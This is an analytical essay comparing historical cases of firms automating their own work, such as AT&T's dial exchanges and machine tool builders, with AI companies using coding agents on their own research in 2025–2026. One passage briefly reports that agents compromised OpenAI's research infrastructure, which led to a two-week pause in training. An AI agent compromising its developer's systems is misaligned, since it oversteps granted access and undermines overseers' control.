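Employment in the American machine tool industry fell from about 108,000 in 1980 to an estimated 68,000 at the end of 1982. A recession and growing imports, especially from Japan, had left builders using only 36% of their capacity. The drop was too sudden for numerical control to have caused it.

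### The Japanese plants

In the early 1980s two Japanese companies, Fanuc and Yamazaki, used their own machines and robots to make more of them. Fanuc made robots and numerical controls, and Yamazaki made machine tools.

Automated plants of this kind relied on flexible manufacturing systems, in which a central computer controls a group of machine tools and the equipment that carries parts between them. This lets the group switch from making one part to another with little human help. West and colleagues report that a typical Japanese system had seven machine tools, cost between $2 million and $8 million, and made parts in batches of 3 to 300.

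A study mission sent to Japan by American machine tool builders reported in 1981 that almost every builder there planned to use these systems in its own plants. At least two had complete plants under construction. Several had already sold systems to customers, so the builders as a group had not waited to perfect the technology in their own plants before selling it.

In the same year, Duke and Brand wrote that the American industry could build unmanned factories for others but couldn't afford to run one, because stoppages would be too expensive. The National Research Council found substantial evidence that the Americans were at least as advanced as the Japanese in flexible manufacturing technology, and thought the two industries differed mainly in how they applied it.

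Japanese builders found it much easier to borrow than American builders did. Their debts were reportedly between 1.5 and 5.6 times their shareholders' capital, while American builders' debts were typically less than half their shareholders' capital. Japanese production was also growing by about 30% a year between 1976 and 1981, which gave the builders a reason to open new plants, and automating a new plant is easier than replacing old machines that still work.

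These plants may also have served as showrooms. The American executives whom West and colleagues interviewed said they wanted computer-aided design and manufacturing partly because experience with it would help them sell to sophisticated customers. Japanese builders had the same incentive. A builder might accept a plant that loses some money if it persuades enough visitors to place an order. A builder's use of its own system is therefore weaker evidence that the system is profitable than a purchase by a customer that doesn't sell such systems.

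But many such customers did buy flexible manufacturing systems. Of the roughly 250 in Japan, only about 10 were in the machine tool industry. Ten is still a lot for a small industry, and more than the "few" that American builders had, but the other 240 or so suggest that the technology was useful for more than display.

The advanced plants were also unusual. Most Japanese machine tool producers employed fewer than ten people. The National Research Council estimated what it cost to make a computer-controlled lathe in each country in 1981:

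| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $72,000 | $55,340 |
| Direct labour | 1,081 hours | 1,384 hours |
| Average hourly wage | $9.16 | $5.90 |

By this estimate, the Japanese lathe took more labour to build but was cheaper because wages were lower and materials cost less. The hours are based on Japan's whole industrial machinery sector, so they don't show how much labour the best plants used. But they suggest that Japan's success in machine tools didn't depend on builders automating their own work.

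### AT&T and the dial telephone

AT&T had none of the American builders' financial problems. It was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century, and its subsidiary Western Electric made all of its equipment. Yet AT&T took most of a century to automate its core work, connecting calls. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, census records and old newspapers to investigate why.

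At a manual exchange, a light on the switchboard showed that someone wanted to make a call. An "A" operator asked for the number and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone. At busy times, an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed the calls and wrote the billing tickets.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. He allegedly suspected the local operator, who was married to a rival undertaker, of diverting his calls. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved a series of selectors until they completed a circuit to the right telephone.

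Strowger's company sold the system to independent telephone companies, and a handful adopted it well before AT&T did. AT&T's engineers visited several of these exchanges in 1904 and tested equipment of their own, but found that it didn't save money or improve the service. Automatic switching took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T recommended it for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The company installed its first dial telephones in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia.

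AT&T therefore started soon after its own engineers judged the technology good enough, although independent companies had been willing to use it much earlier. The conversion then took decades. About 32% of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

### A job connected to every other job

Feigenbaum and Gross give two main reasons for the delay. The first is that almost everything else at AT&T depended on the operators. Dial service required new telephones, directories, billing methods and sometimes buildings. AT&T also had to find new ways to handle emergencies and wrong numbers, persuade regulators to approve new prices, and teach the public to dial.

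Telephone numbers also had to change. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside them. Someone who used to ask for "Main 1234" could dial M, A and I, which the equipment received as 6, 2 and 4, followed by 1234.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such connections can block automation. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, involves a task of its own and a task that all the activities share, which at AT&T was connecting calls. Automating either task reduces the cost of the activity by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, reduces it by a further β. If an activity would otherwise cost 1, and we choose α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 for illustration, then:

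- **No automation:** 1 − 0.15 = 0.85
- **Automatic switching only:** 1 − 0.10 = 0.90
- **Automation of both tasks:** 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65

If β is greater than α/2, replacing only the switchboard makes the firm worse off, because the new equipment doesn't fit the way everyone else works. Replacing everything makes each call much cheaper, but the firm has to pay for all the changes, and the equipment has to be good enough to justify them.

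The model explains why a company might wait and then change a great deal at once. It can't show how large β was at AT&T, and nobody has measured it. The best support for it is the long list of changes AT&T made.

### Why small towns waited

AT&T had worked out most of these changes by the 1920s, so they can't explain why manual exchanges lasted another 50 years. The second reason is that automatic switching paid for itself only where there were enough telephones.

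A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections. With 1,000 subscribers that is about half a million, and with 45,000 it is just over a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows in the same way. In simplified form, if automatic equipment costs *F* and saves *s* for each possible connection, it pays when *sn*²/2 is greater than *F*, or when

*n* > √(2*F*/*s*).

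Engineers would have to cut the equipment's cost by three quarters, or make it save four times as much, for it to be worthwhile in a town half the size. Even with steady technical progress, the equipment would therefore take a long time to reach the smallest places.

The order in which cities changed over fits this explanation well. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of new dial service and ranked cities by their size in 1910:

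| Rank by population | Cities with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

AT&T's managers also worried about a shortage of operators. A 1930 memo warned that if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But dial service didn't arrive earlier in places where more young women already had jobs, so the size of the market seems to have mattered more than the local supply of labour.

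The formula probably exaggerates how quickly manual service became more expensive, since people don't call everyone they could call. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had any dial exchanges, the number of telephones in the United States grew fivefold, but the number of employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These are national totals, so they could hide rising costs in New York or Chicago.

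The independent companies also don't fit well with a theory based on size. They first used Strowger's system mainly in small rural exchanges, which AT&T automated last. These exchanges had too few calls to pay someone to run the switchboard all night, so an automatic switch let them offer night service they otherwise couldn't. They probably also had fewer established ways of working to change.

AT&T may also have automated slowly because it was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this was decisive, because regulators let the company raise prices to pay for new equipment, and because other countries were just as slow. Britain automated its exchanges between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show whether competition would have made AT&T move faster.

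### What happened to the operators

In 1920, the telephone industry employed roughly 140,000 operators, who made up 65% of its workforce. By 1930, almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials, but the number of operators had grown to nearly 190,000 because the network was expanding faster than the company was automating it.

The effect was much clearer within a single city. Feigenbaum and Gross compared employment in cities of up to 100,000 people before and after dial service arrived, using cities without it as a control. Their estimate, −0.443 in logarithms, means the number of operators fell by about 36%, although they describe the fall as nearly 50%. The exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries. They also hired more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, but far too few to replace the lost jobs.

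*Answering the Call of Automation*, a related paper by Feigenbaum and Gross, followed individual operators through the census. Ten years after the change, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work. Younger women who came after them were no less likely to have a job, because offices, restaurants and other employers were hiring.

Dial service didn't noticeably speed up the industry's gains in efficiency, at least at first. The number of employees per million calls fell by 23% in the 15 years before 1917 and by 18% in the next 20 years. The Depression reduced the number of calls in the 1930s, and many exchanges were still manual in 1937, so the later figure may understate what the technology could do.

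### Early and late adopters

In both industries, some organisations adopted the same technology decades before others:

| Earlier adopter | Later adopter | Main difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft makers | American machine tool builders | The Air Force paid for NC, and aircraft parts were hard to make without it |
| Leading Japanese builders | American builders | Easier borrowing and fast growth, which called for new plants |
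| Some rural independents | AT&T | Less to reorganise, and no affordable way to provide service at night |
| AT&T's large exchanges | AT&T's small exchanges | Enough calls to cover the cost of the equipment |

None of these differences was in technical knowledge. American builders understood NC at least as well as the aircraft makers who bought it, and the same engineers worked on AT&T's large and small exchanges. Money wasn't enough either, since AT&T had plenty. Its engineers could design a switch to suit the company, but they still had to change millions of customers' telephones, bills and habits before it was useful.

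## AI companies in 2025 and 2026

An AI company that uses its own model to write code has much less to reorganise than AT&T did, because the work stays inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their coding they have handed to AI. Both companies sell the tools they use for this, which is a reason for some caution about their figures. However, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and made its own estimate of how fast the company's models were improving.

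### A short lead over customers

Before 2025, Anthropic's engineers mostly used AI by asking a chatbot for a short piece of code and pasting it into a file. A coding agent does more of the job. If an engineer asks it to fix a failing test, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Until then, AI had written a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, the share was over 80%.

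Customers could try the preview too, and Claude Code went on general release that May, so almost all of the increase at Anthropic happened while customers had the same tool. Anthropic's staff may have used early versions for some time before the preview, but they weren't yet using them to write much of the company's code.

It is harder to tell how far behind the customers were. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Comparing that figure with Anthropic's 80% would exaggerate the company's lead, because public commits include the work of students and hobbyists but leave out companies' private code, and because many programmers use agents from other suppliers.

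Anthropic had a clearer lead with its models, which came from holding back a product rather than from adopting it more skilfully. In March 2026 its researchers were rating their own output with Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet announced and later offered only to selected organisations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also reviewed data on unreleased models when it visited.

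OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have adopted coding agents earlier than other programmers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used them every day, and the usage would have cost a customer more than $600 a day. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that OpenAI began using agents heavily in 2026, "like pretty much everyone else".

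Google's account is vaguer. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, the company says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task", but it gives no figures.

### How much of the research AI does

The 80% figure is for lines of code, and writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI R&D that AI performs. According to Chan and colleagues, the share completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In the spring of 2026, then, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, but people were still closely involved in most of its research.

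If that 26% of the work took no staff time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that the whole would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because supervising agents takes time.

OpenAI instead measures how long agents run. Until June, agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This ratio doesn't show how much of the research agents did, because an agent can run all day on a task that a person would finish in an hour, or produce something that nobody uses.

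Anthropic's staff still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach has reached a dead end. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

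Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer better in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

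Choosing moments when people had gone wrong favoured the models. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly one time in ten, a model with these scores would have the better idea about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%).

AI did much better when people had already defined the problem. Anthropic tested how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between them in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed all of their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written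 the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

As agents produced more code, people had more to check, and Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. It now has an automated reviewer read each proposed change first. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website, so it is useful but other checks are still needed.

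These measurements show the work changing, but not whether AI replaced anyone, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives staff numbers alongside them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Staff report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything went well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

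### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic warns that both figures overstate the gain. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. AI also made it practical to do jobs that engineers had been putting off. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed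 four years to do this, but the company didn't save four years of work, because no manager would have assigned anyone to it for that long.

The eightfold figure could still imply a large gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that only Claude checked his mathematics.

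A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose code accounts for a third of the inputs to research and nothing else changes. Under a formula economists commonly use, eight times as much code would double research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If each new line were only half as useful as an old one, the useful amount of code would have risen fourfold, and output would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6.

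*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, challenges the survey figure on different grounds. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe if the observed gain really was fourfold. The author guesses that making all research staff work five times as fast would be enough to double the pace, so a real fourfold gain would have achieved most of that speedup. If that is right, either staff overestimated how much more they were producing or Anthropic underestimated how much such a gain would speed up progress.

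### A trial that developers no longer want to join

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives reason to distrust surveys of this kind. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

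The tools of the time could write code that ran, but their output often wasn't good enough to use. METR (2025) later gave an AI agent a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests, but it very rarely passed human review.

Those tools are now badly out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the trial with newer ones, many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. The developers who expected to benefit most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR called the new data an unreliable signal, but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early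 2026 than it had a year before.

IBM's and Intel's chip designers had to be pushed to use logic synthesis, and many developers left their CASE tools unused, but METR's volunteers turned down paid work to keep using AI. The volunteers weren't employees of AI companies, which suggests that technical staff may now be willing to automate their own work wherever they work. Their enthusiasm doesn't prove that the tools save time, since METR's first group liked AI while it was slowing them down.

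With no reliable trial of recent tools, surveys are the main evidence on individual productivity. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The difference between speed and value matters for Anthropic's survey too, because a researcher who produces four times as many analyses may not produce four times the value if they ran the most valuable one first.

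### Did progress speed up?

Research needs computing power for experiments as well as staff time, and Chan and colleagues point out that training a new model can take three months or more. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company's records began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a lot.

METR made the most direct attempt to measure the pace. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

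Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate is based on a single score Anthropic calculates from its models' results on many tests. From October 2025 onwards, this score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

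METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training had not caused the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is much less than the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold gain in the staff survey, as expected from Amdahl's law.

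Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR accepted no payment, but one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

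Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it announced that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low.

A doubling in one year could still be a one-off gain. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate, coding agents will have sped up its work once, much as FORTRAN sped up programmers' work. Progress would keep accelerating only if the rate kept rising with each new model. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described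 early signs that this might change.

Agents caused one delay at OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Microsoft's Windows developers sometimes lost their email because they ran unfinished software, and OpenAI took a similar but more serious risk by giving new agents access to the systems it used to build their successors.

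### Producers first, or software first?

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. AI companies are a tiny part of that group, so most of the firms in it are customers. Their high rate of use suggests that AI suits software work even at firms that didn't make the AI. But the survey counts a publisher that occasionally asks a chatbot for a headline the same way as a software company whose agents write most of its code, so the assimilation gap between adopting AI and using it extensively could be very large.

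OpenAI's figures show that use of agents grew faster among its researchers than on its other teams. All of them work for the company that makes the agents, so working for a producer can't explain the difference, but the type of work might. OpenAI doesn't report which other teams it compared. If use grew faster among researchers than among product engineers, who also write software, that would suggest that something about research matters. Faster growth than among salespeople would only confirm that agents are good at code.

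Producers may also have a cost advantage. At $600 a day, a researcher who worked 250 days a year would use $150,000 of AI at customers' prices. Few customers would spend that much on every programmer. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, plus whatever it could have earned by selling the same computing power. That may let its staff use agents for jobs that a bank would find too expensive.

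If AI research is among the first kinds of work that AI automates, another reason may be that AI companies chose it. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that it met this goal, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its model made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Companies that set such goals have good reason to train their models to meet them.

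AI companies would probably train their models to write code even if they didn't want to automate their own research, because customers pay for it. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that about 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude involved coding. Some of the coding ability that AI companies now use for research may be a by-product of selling to programmers.

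To separate these explanations, somebody would have to measure the same kinds of work at AI companies and elsewhere. The following percentages are invented to show what to look for. Each is the share of the work that AI does with little supervision:

| | Software work | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 80% | 20% |
| Other firms, if software is easy to automate everywhere | 75% | 15% |
| Other firms, if producers have an advantage in their core work | 30% | 15% |

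In the second row, other firms are 5 points behind on both kinds of work, so nearly all of the difference comes from the work itself. In the third row, they are 5 points behind on office work but 50 points behind on software. That would be strong evidence for a producer's advantage, but only if every firm had access to the same models at similar prices. Otherwise, the AI company might be ahead only because it kept its best model to itself or paid less to run it.

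Even a 50-point gap could come from training models specifically for AI research, which would help a bank's programmers less than it helped OpenAI's. University AI researchers would make a useful comparison because they do similar work but didn't build the model. If they automated as much of their research as OpenAI did, training aimed at AI research would better explain the gap. OpenAI's inside knowledge would be the better explanation if they lagged well behind with the same model and budget.

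Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report standard figures on how much of their research they automate. Those figures would fill in the top row of the table, but someone would still have to collect matching ones from the banks, software firms and universities that use the same models.

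## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table answers the four questions for each case, with the makers' delay counted from anyone's first serious use of the technology.

| Case | First serious users | Makers' delay | Share of makers' core work | Staff and pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay calculator at Bell Labs | Its makers, 1940 | None | Calculations for electrical networks | No figures; Bell Labs lost its lead after the war |
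| Computers at Univac and IBM | Census Bureau, 1951 | 3–5 years at Univac, about 7 at IBM | Records, checking and wiring; later most chip layout | Circuits per large IBM machine rose from 9,000 to 460,000; no staff figures |
| Logic synthesis at IBM | Its makers, 1982 | About 5 years to reach every chip | Choice of gates, with some corrections by hand | Across the industry, output per designer rose but so did design costs |
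| FORTRAN | United Aircraft, a customer, 1956 | More than 9 years for IBM's operating systems | Little at IBM | The number of programmers grew fast |
| CASE tools | Firms that bought them | Unknown | Unknown; 27% of the workload at customers in one survey | Code generators helped, diagramming tools mostly didn't |
| Engelbart's NLS | Its makers | None | Most writing and programming passed through it, but people did the thinking | Funding ended before the breakthrough that staff hoped for |
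| Unix | Its makers | None | Routine steps in writing and combining programs | The group grew; no sign of acceleration |
| Windows NT | Its makers, 1991 | None, but under orders | Very little | Developers rose from 200 to 2,000 in ten years |
| Numerical control at American machine tool builders | Aircraft makers | Not yet routine after 30 years | 10% of their machines in 1982 | Output per hour grew 1.1% a year |
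| Flexible manufacturing in Japan | Unclear | Unclear | High in a few advanced plants | Production grew 30% a year, for several reasons |
| Dial exchanges at AT&T | Independent telephone companies | At least 15 years to begin, another 59 to finish | 32% of telephones by 1930, all by 1978 | Operators fell by about 36% in cities that changed over |
| AI coding agents | Makers and customers, months apart at most | Little more than a year | Over 80% of Anthropic's code, but far less of its research | Progress perhaps twice as fast; no staff figures |

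Excluding the AI companies, there are eleven historical cases. In four, the makers automated their own work early by choice: the relay calculator, logic synthesis, NLS and Unix. For logic synthesis, the choice was made by a manager at IBM, and many chip designers disliked it. In five other cases, the makers were late or needed an order. The Windows NT team was early but under orders, while the computer companies, IBM's system programmers, the American machine tool builders and AT&T were late. IBM's place in the late group is debatable, since it was late only compared with customers who already had a computer. The evidence on the last two cases, CASE tools and the Japanese plants, is too thin to classify them.

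Only two cases show sustained feedback, and they are two periods of one history: the computers that helped to design their successors, and the chip design software that came after them. In the Computer History Museum's *John Darringer Oral History* (2010), the leader of IBM's synthesis project describes another round of this feedback. IBM's designers began using the synthesis program on the microprocessor for its RS/6000 workstation, and in 1989 IBM decided to rewrite the program to run on workstations. But the old version took only minutes per chip, and designers ran it overnight, so faster computers can't have saved them much waiting. Unix may be a third case, although nobody measured how much its tools sped up work on new ones. None of the eleven cases offers good evidence that feedback made progress accelerate.

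All four groups that were early by choice had built the tool for their own use. When a company built something mainly for customers, as with IBM's computers, FORTRAN, machine tools and Windows NT, its own staff adopted it late or had to be ordered to use it. AT&T is the exception, because it made switches for its own exchanges and still took decades to install them. AI companies build coding agents for their own use and for sale, so they resemble both groups.

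### Conditions for early self-adoption

A product may almost always need to do its producer's own kind of work before the producer will willingly adopt it early, but that is clearly not enough. All four willing adopters made products that met this condition. FORTRAN also fits, since a language for algebra was little help in writing compilers. Windows NT is an exception, because an operating system doesn't write code and the team still used it two years before customers could buy it. AT&T and the machine tool builders met the condition but were slow to adopt their own products, even though AT&T's switches did exactly what its operators did and a builder could use its machine tools to make parts for the next ones.

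Another plausible condition for automating early is having more work than people can do. Kloomok and colleagues wrote in 1958 that routine, repetitive work was growing relative to creative engineering. According to Case and colleagues, one reason this continued is that the average wire gets longer as engineers put more circuits into a package, so doubling the circuits more than doubles the wiring. A shortage of designers also persuaded an IBM manager to risk logic synthesis on 100 chips. However, Engelbart's staff and the Unix programmers automated early without facing an overload like this. And although AT&T's managers feared in 1930 that they would run out of young women to hire, the company still had a manual exchange in 1978.

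Tolerance for faults helps to explain why small research groups were quick to automate their own work. Engelbart's staff and the Unix programmers could put up with a crash, whereas a mistake in a finished chip was very expensive. IBM could still use an unreliable synthesis program because another program proved whether the gates matched the designers' specification, so a bad result usually meant only another run. Other cases don't fit this explanation. Windows NT's developers trusted their source code to a prototype file system, and OpenAI kept using agents after they compromised its research infrastructure, though faults in both cases could do serious harm. American machine tool builders were slow to automate, even though a spoiled part would presumably have cost them little.

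Makers can also alter a tool when it doesn't suit them. Darringer's team spoke to the chip designers almost every day, and one member got them to agree on a common layout for the diagrams. When staff at an IBM site in Germany decided that synthesis wouldn't work, Darringer spent a week there explaining how to use it differently. Darringer and colleagues credit many of IBM's innovations to close cooperation between the product, technology and tool teams, though as toolmakers they have reason to favor this explanation. AT&T and the machine tool builders could also alter their equipment, but they weren't early to automate.

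Customers can sometimes modify a product themselves. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) compared machines that run chemical tests in hospital laboratories. Technicon built its machines from modules joined by plastic tubing, and users were the first to adapt 74% of the test methods its customers ran most often. Du Pont's machines were harder to modify, and Du Pont sold no methods that users had adapted. The maker's advantage therefore depends partly on how hard the product is for customers to modify.

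The last condition is that specialist vendors have not taken over tool-making. When Darringer's project began, IBM had to write its own chip design tools because vendors such as Mentor and Daisy didn't exist yet. But many firms keep making their own tools after vendors appear. In the mid-1980s, more than 40 companies sold computer-aided design systems, yet 23% of the 136 firms in a survey that von Hippel describes had built their own system for designing circuit boards.

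The survey gives two possible reasons why firms built their own systems. One group of 33 firms, all of which had done so, designed boards with an average of 6.8 layers of wiring, compared with just over four at the other firms. Their work was harder, so the systems on sale may not have been good enough. They had also started using such systems in 1973 on average, six or seven years before the others, when there was probably less to buy. The American machine tool builders are another problem for the rule, because they were the specialist vendors and used little of what they sold.

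No single condition separates the early cases from the late ones. A combination might do better, but five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and with only nine cases, one could easily fit by luck. The two longest delays also had causes other than these five conditions, such as the American builders' shortage of money and AT&T's dependence on its customers.

### Firms that invent their own equipment

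von Hippel's samples are the only systematic evidence on a related question, which is who invents the tools an industry uses. For each innovation, he and his students identified whoever first developed it to a useful state. They then classified the inventor by how it stood to benefit: from using the innovation, from manufacturing it, or from supplying materials or parts for it.

| Type of innovation | Sampled | Inventor known | Developed by users |
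|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments | 111 | 94 | 77% |
| Equipment for making semiconductors and circuit boards | 49 | 43 | 67% |
| Wire termination equipment | 20 | 18 | 11% |
| Plastics additives | 16 | 12 | 8% |
| Tractor shovels | 16 | 16 | 6% |

In the sample of semiconductor and circuit-board production steps, users developed the equipment for the first commercial version of every step that needed a new machine. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by Users* reports similar findings from other industries. Oil refining firms developed nearly all of the most important refining innovations, and makers of textiles, guns and sewing machines were important early developers of machine tools.

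The 67% measures how often users invented the equipment they needed, not how often producers were the first to use the technology they sell. A chip maker that invents a furnace for its factory sells chips, not furnaces. To use what it sells, it would have to design its next chip on computers that contain its current one. Boeing sells aircraft and uses machine tools. Of 24 process machines invented by users, only two reached the market because a user firm began making them for sale. Of the 31 users behind major instrument improvements whose employer is known, 26 worked at universities or research institutes rather than companies.

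An AI company that writes code with an agent it also sells is both the agent's user and its manufacturer. This arrangement matters most here, but von Hippel mostly left such cases out of his samples because it was often impossible to tell which role had motivated the inventor.

A firm that builds its own tool can have a long head start. When a user firm ordered copies of its machine from an equipment manufacturer, the first commercial sale came an average of one year after the invention. When the design spread through contacts between several firms, the average was 3.7 years. A user could also profit from a machine while keeping it secret inside its factory, whereas a manufacturer had to show it to buyers. An AI company can do the same by keeping its best model for internal use.

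von Hippel explains who innovates mainly by who expects to profit, not by who knows most. Wire termination equipment is a good example. Companies that sold electrical connectors developed ten of the twelve machines in the sample that attached connectors to wires, and none of the machines that only cut and stripped the wire. They wanted to sell more connectors. By this reasoning, an AI company would automate its research early because it expects a faster route to the next model to be valuable. The historical cases fit an explanation based on incentives and money better than one based on technical knowledge, which the late adopters usually had.

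Knowing a job well can even be a handicap. In a 1942 experiment that von Hippel cites, people solved puzzles about pouring water between jars. Of those who had just learned a complicated formula, 81% kept using it when a simpler method would have worked, while nobody in the comparison group used it. Chip design is a very different task, but the designers who wouldn't give up their favourite tricks may have had the same trouble.

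### How cases get into the record

We know about most of these cases from written accounts, often by people who took part. Case and colleagues state that their history mainly highlights IBM's achievements. It concentrates on the company's central design automation groups and leaves out many programs written at individual laboratories. A computer maker that never thought of using its machines for design would have had no reason to publish a paper about it.

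This can distort a count badly. Suppose 100 producers could use their own technology in their core work, and 20 do so early. If half of those 20 publish an account, but only 5% of the other 80 do, the record will contain ten early adopters and four others. A historian would find early self-adoption in 71% of the recorded cases, when the true figure is 20%.

Even von Hippel's careful research sampled only innovations that succeeded commercially. His team identified the inventor of all 48 of the original instruments and major improvements, but couldn't do so for 17 of the 63 minor improvements because the people involved couldn't remember. A failed attempt by a few engineers to use their company's product would probably leave even less of a record.

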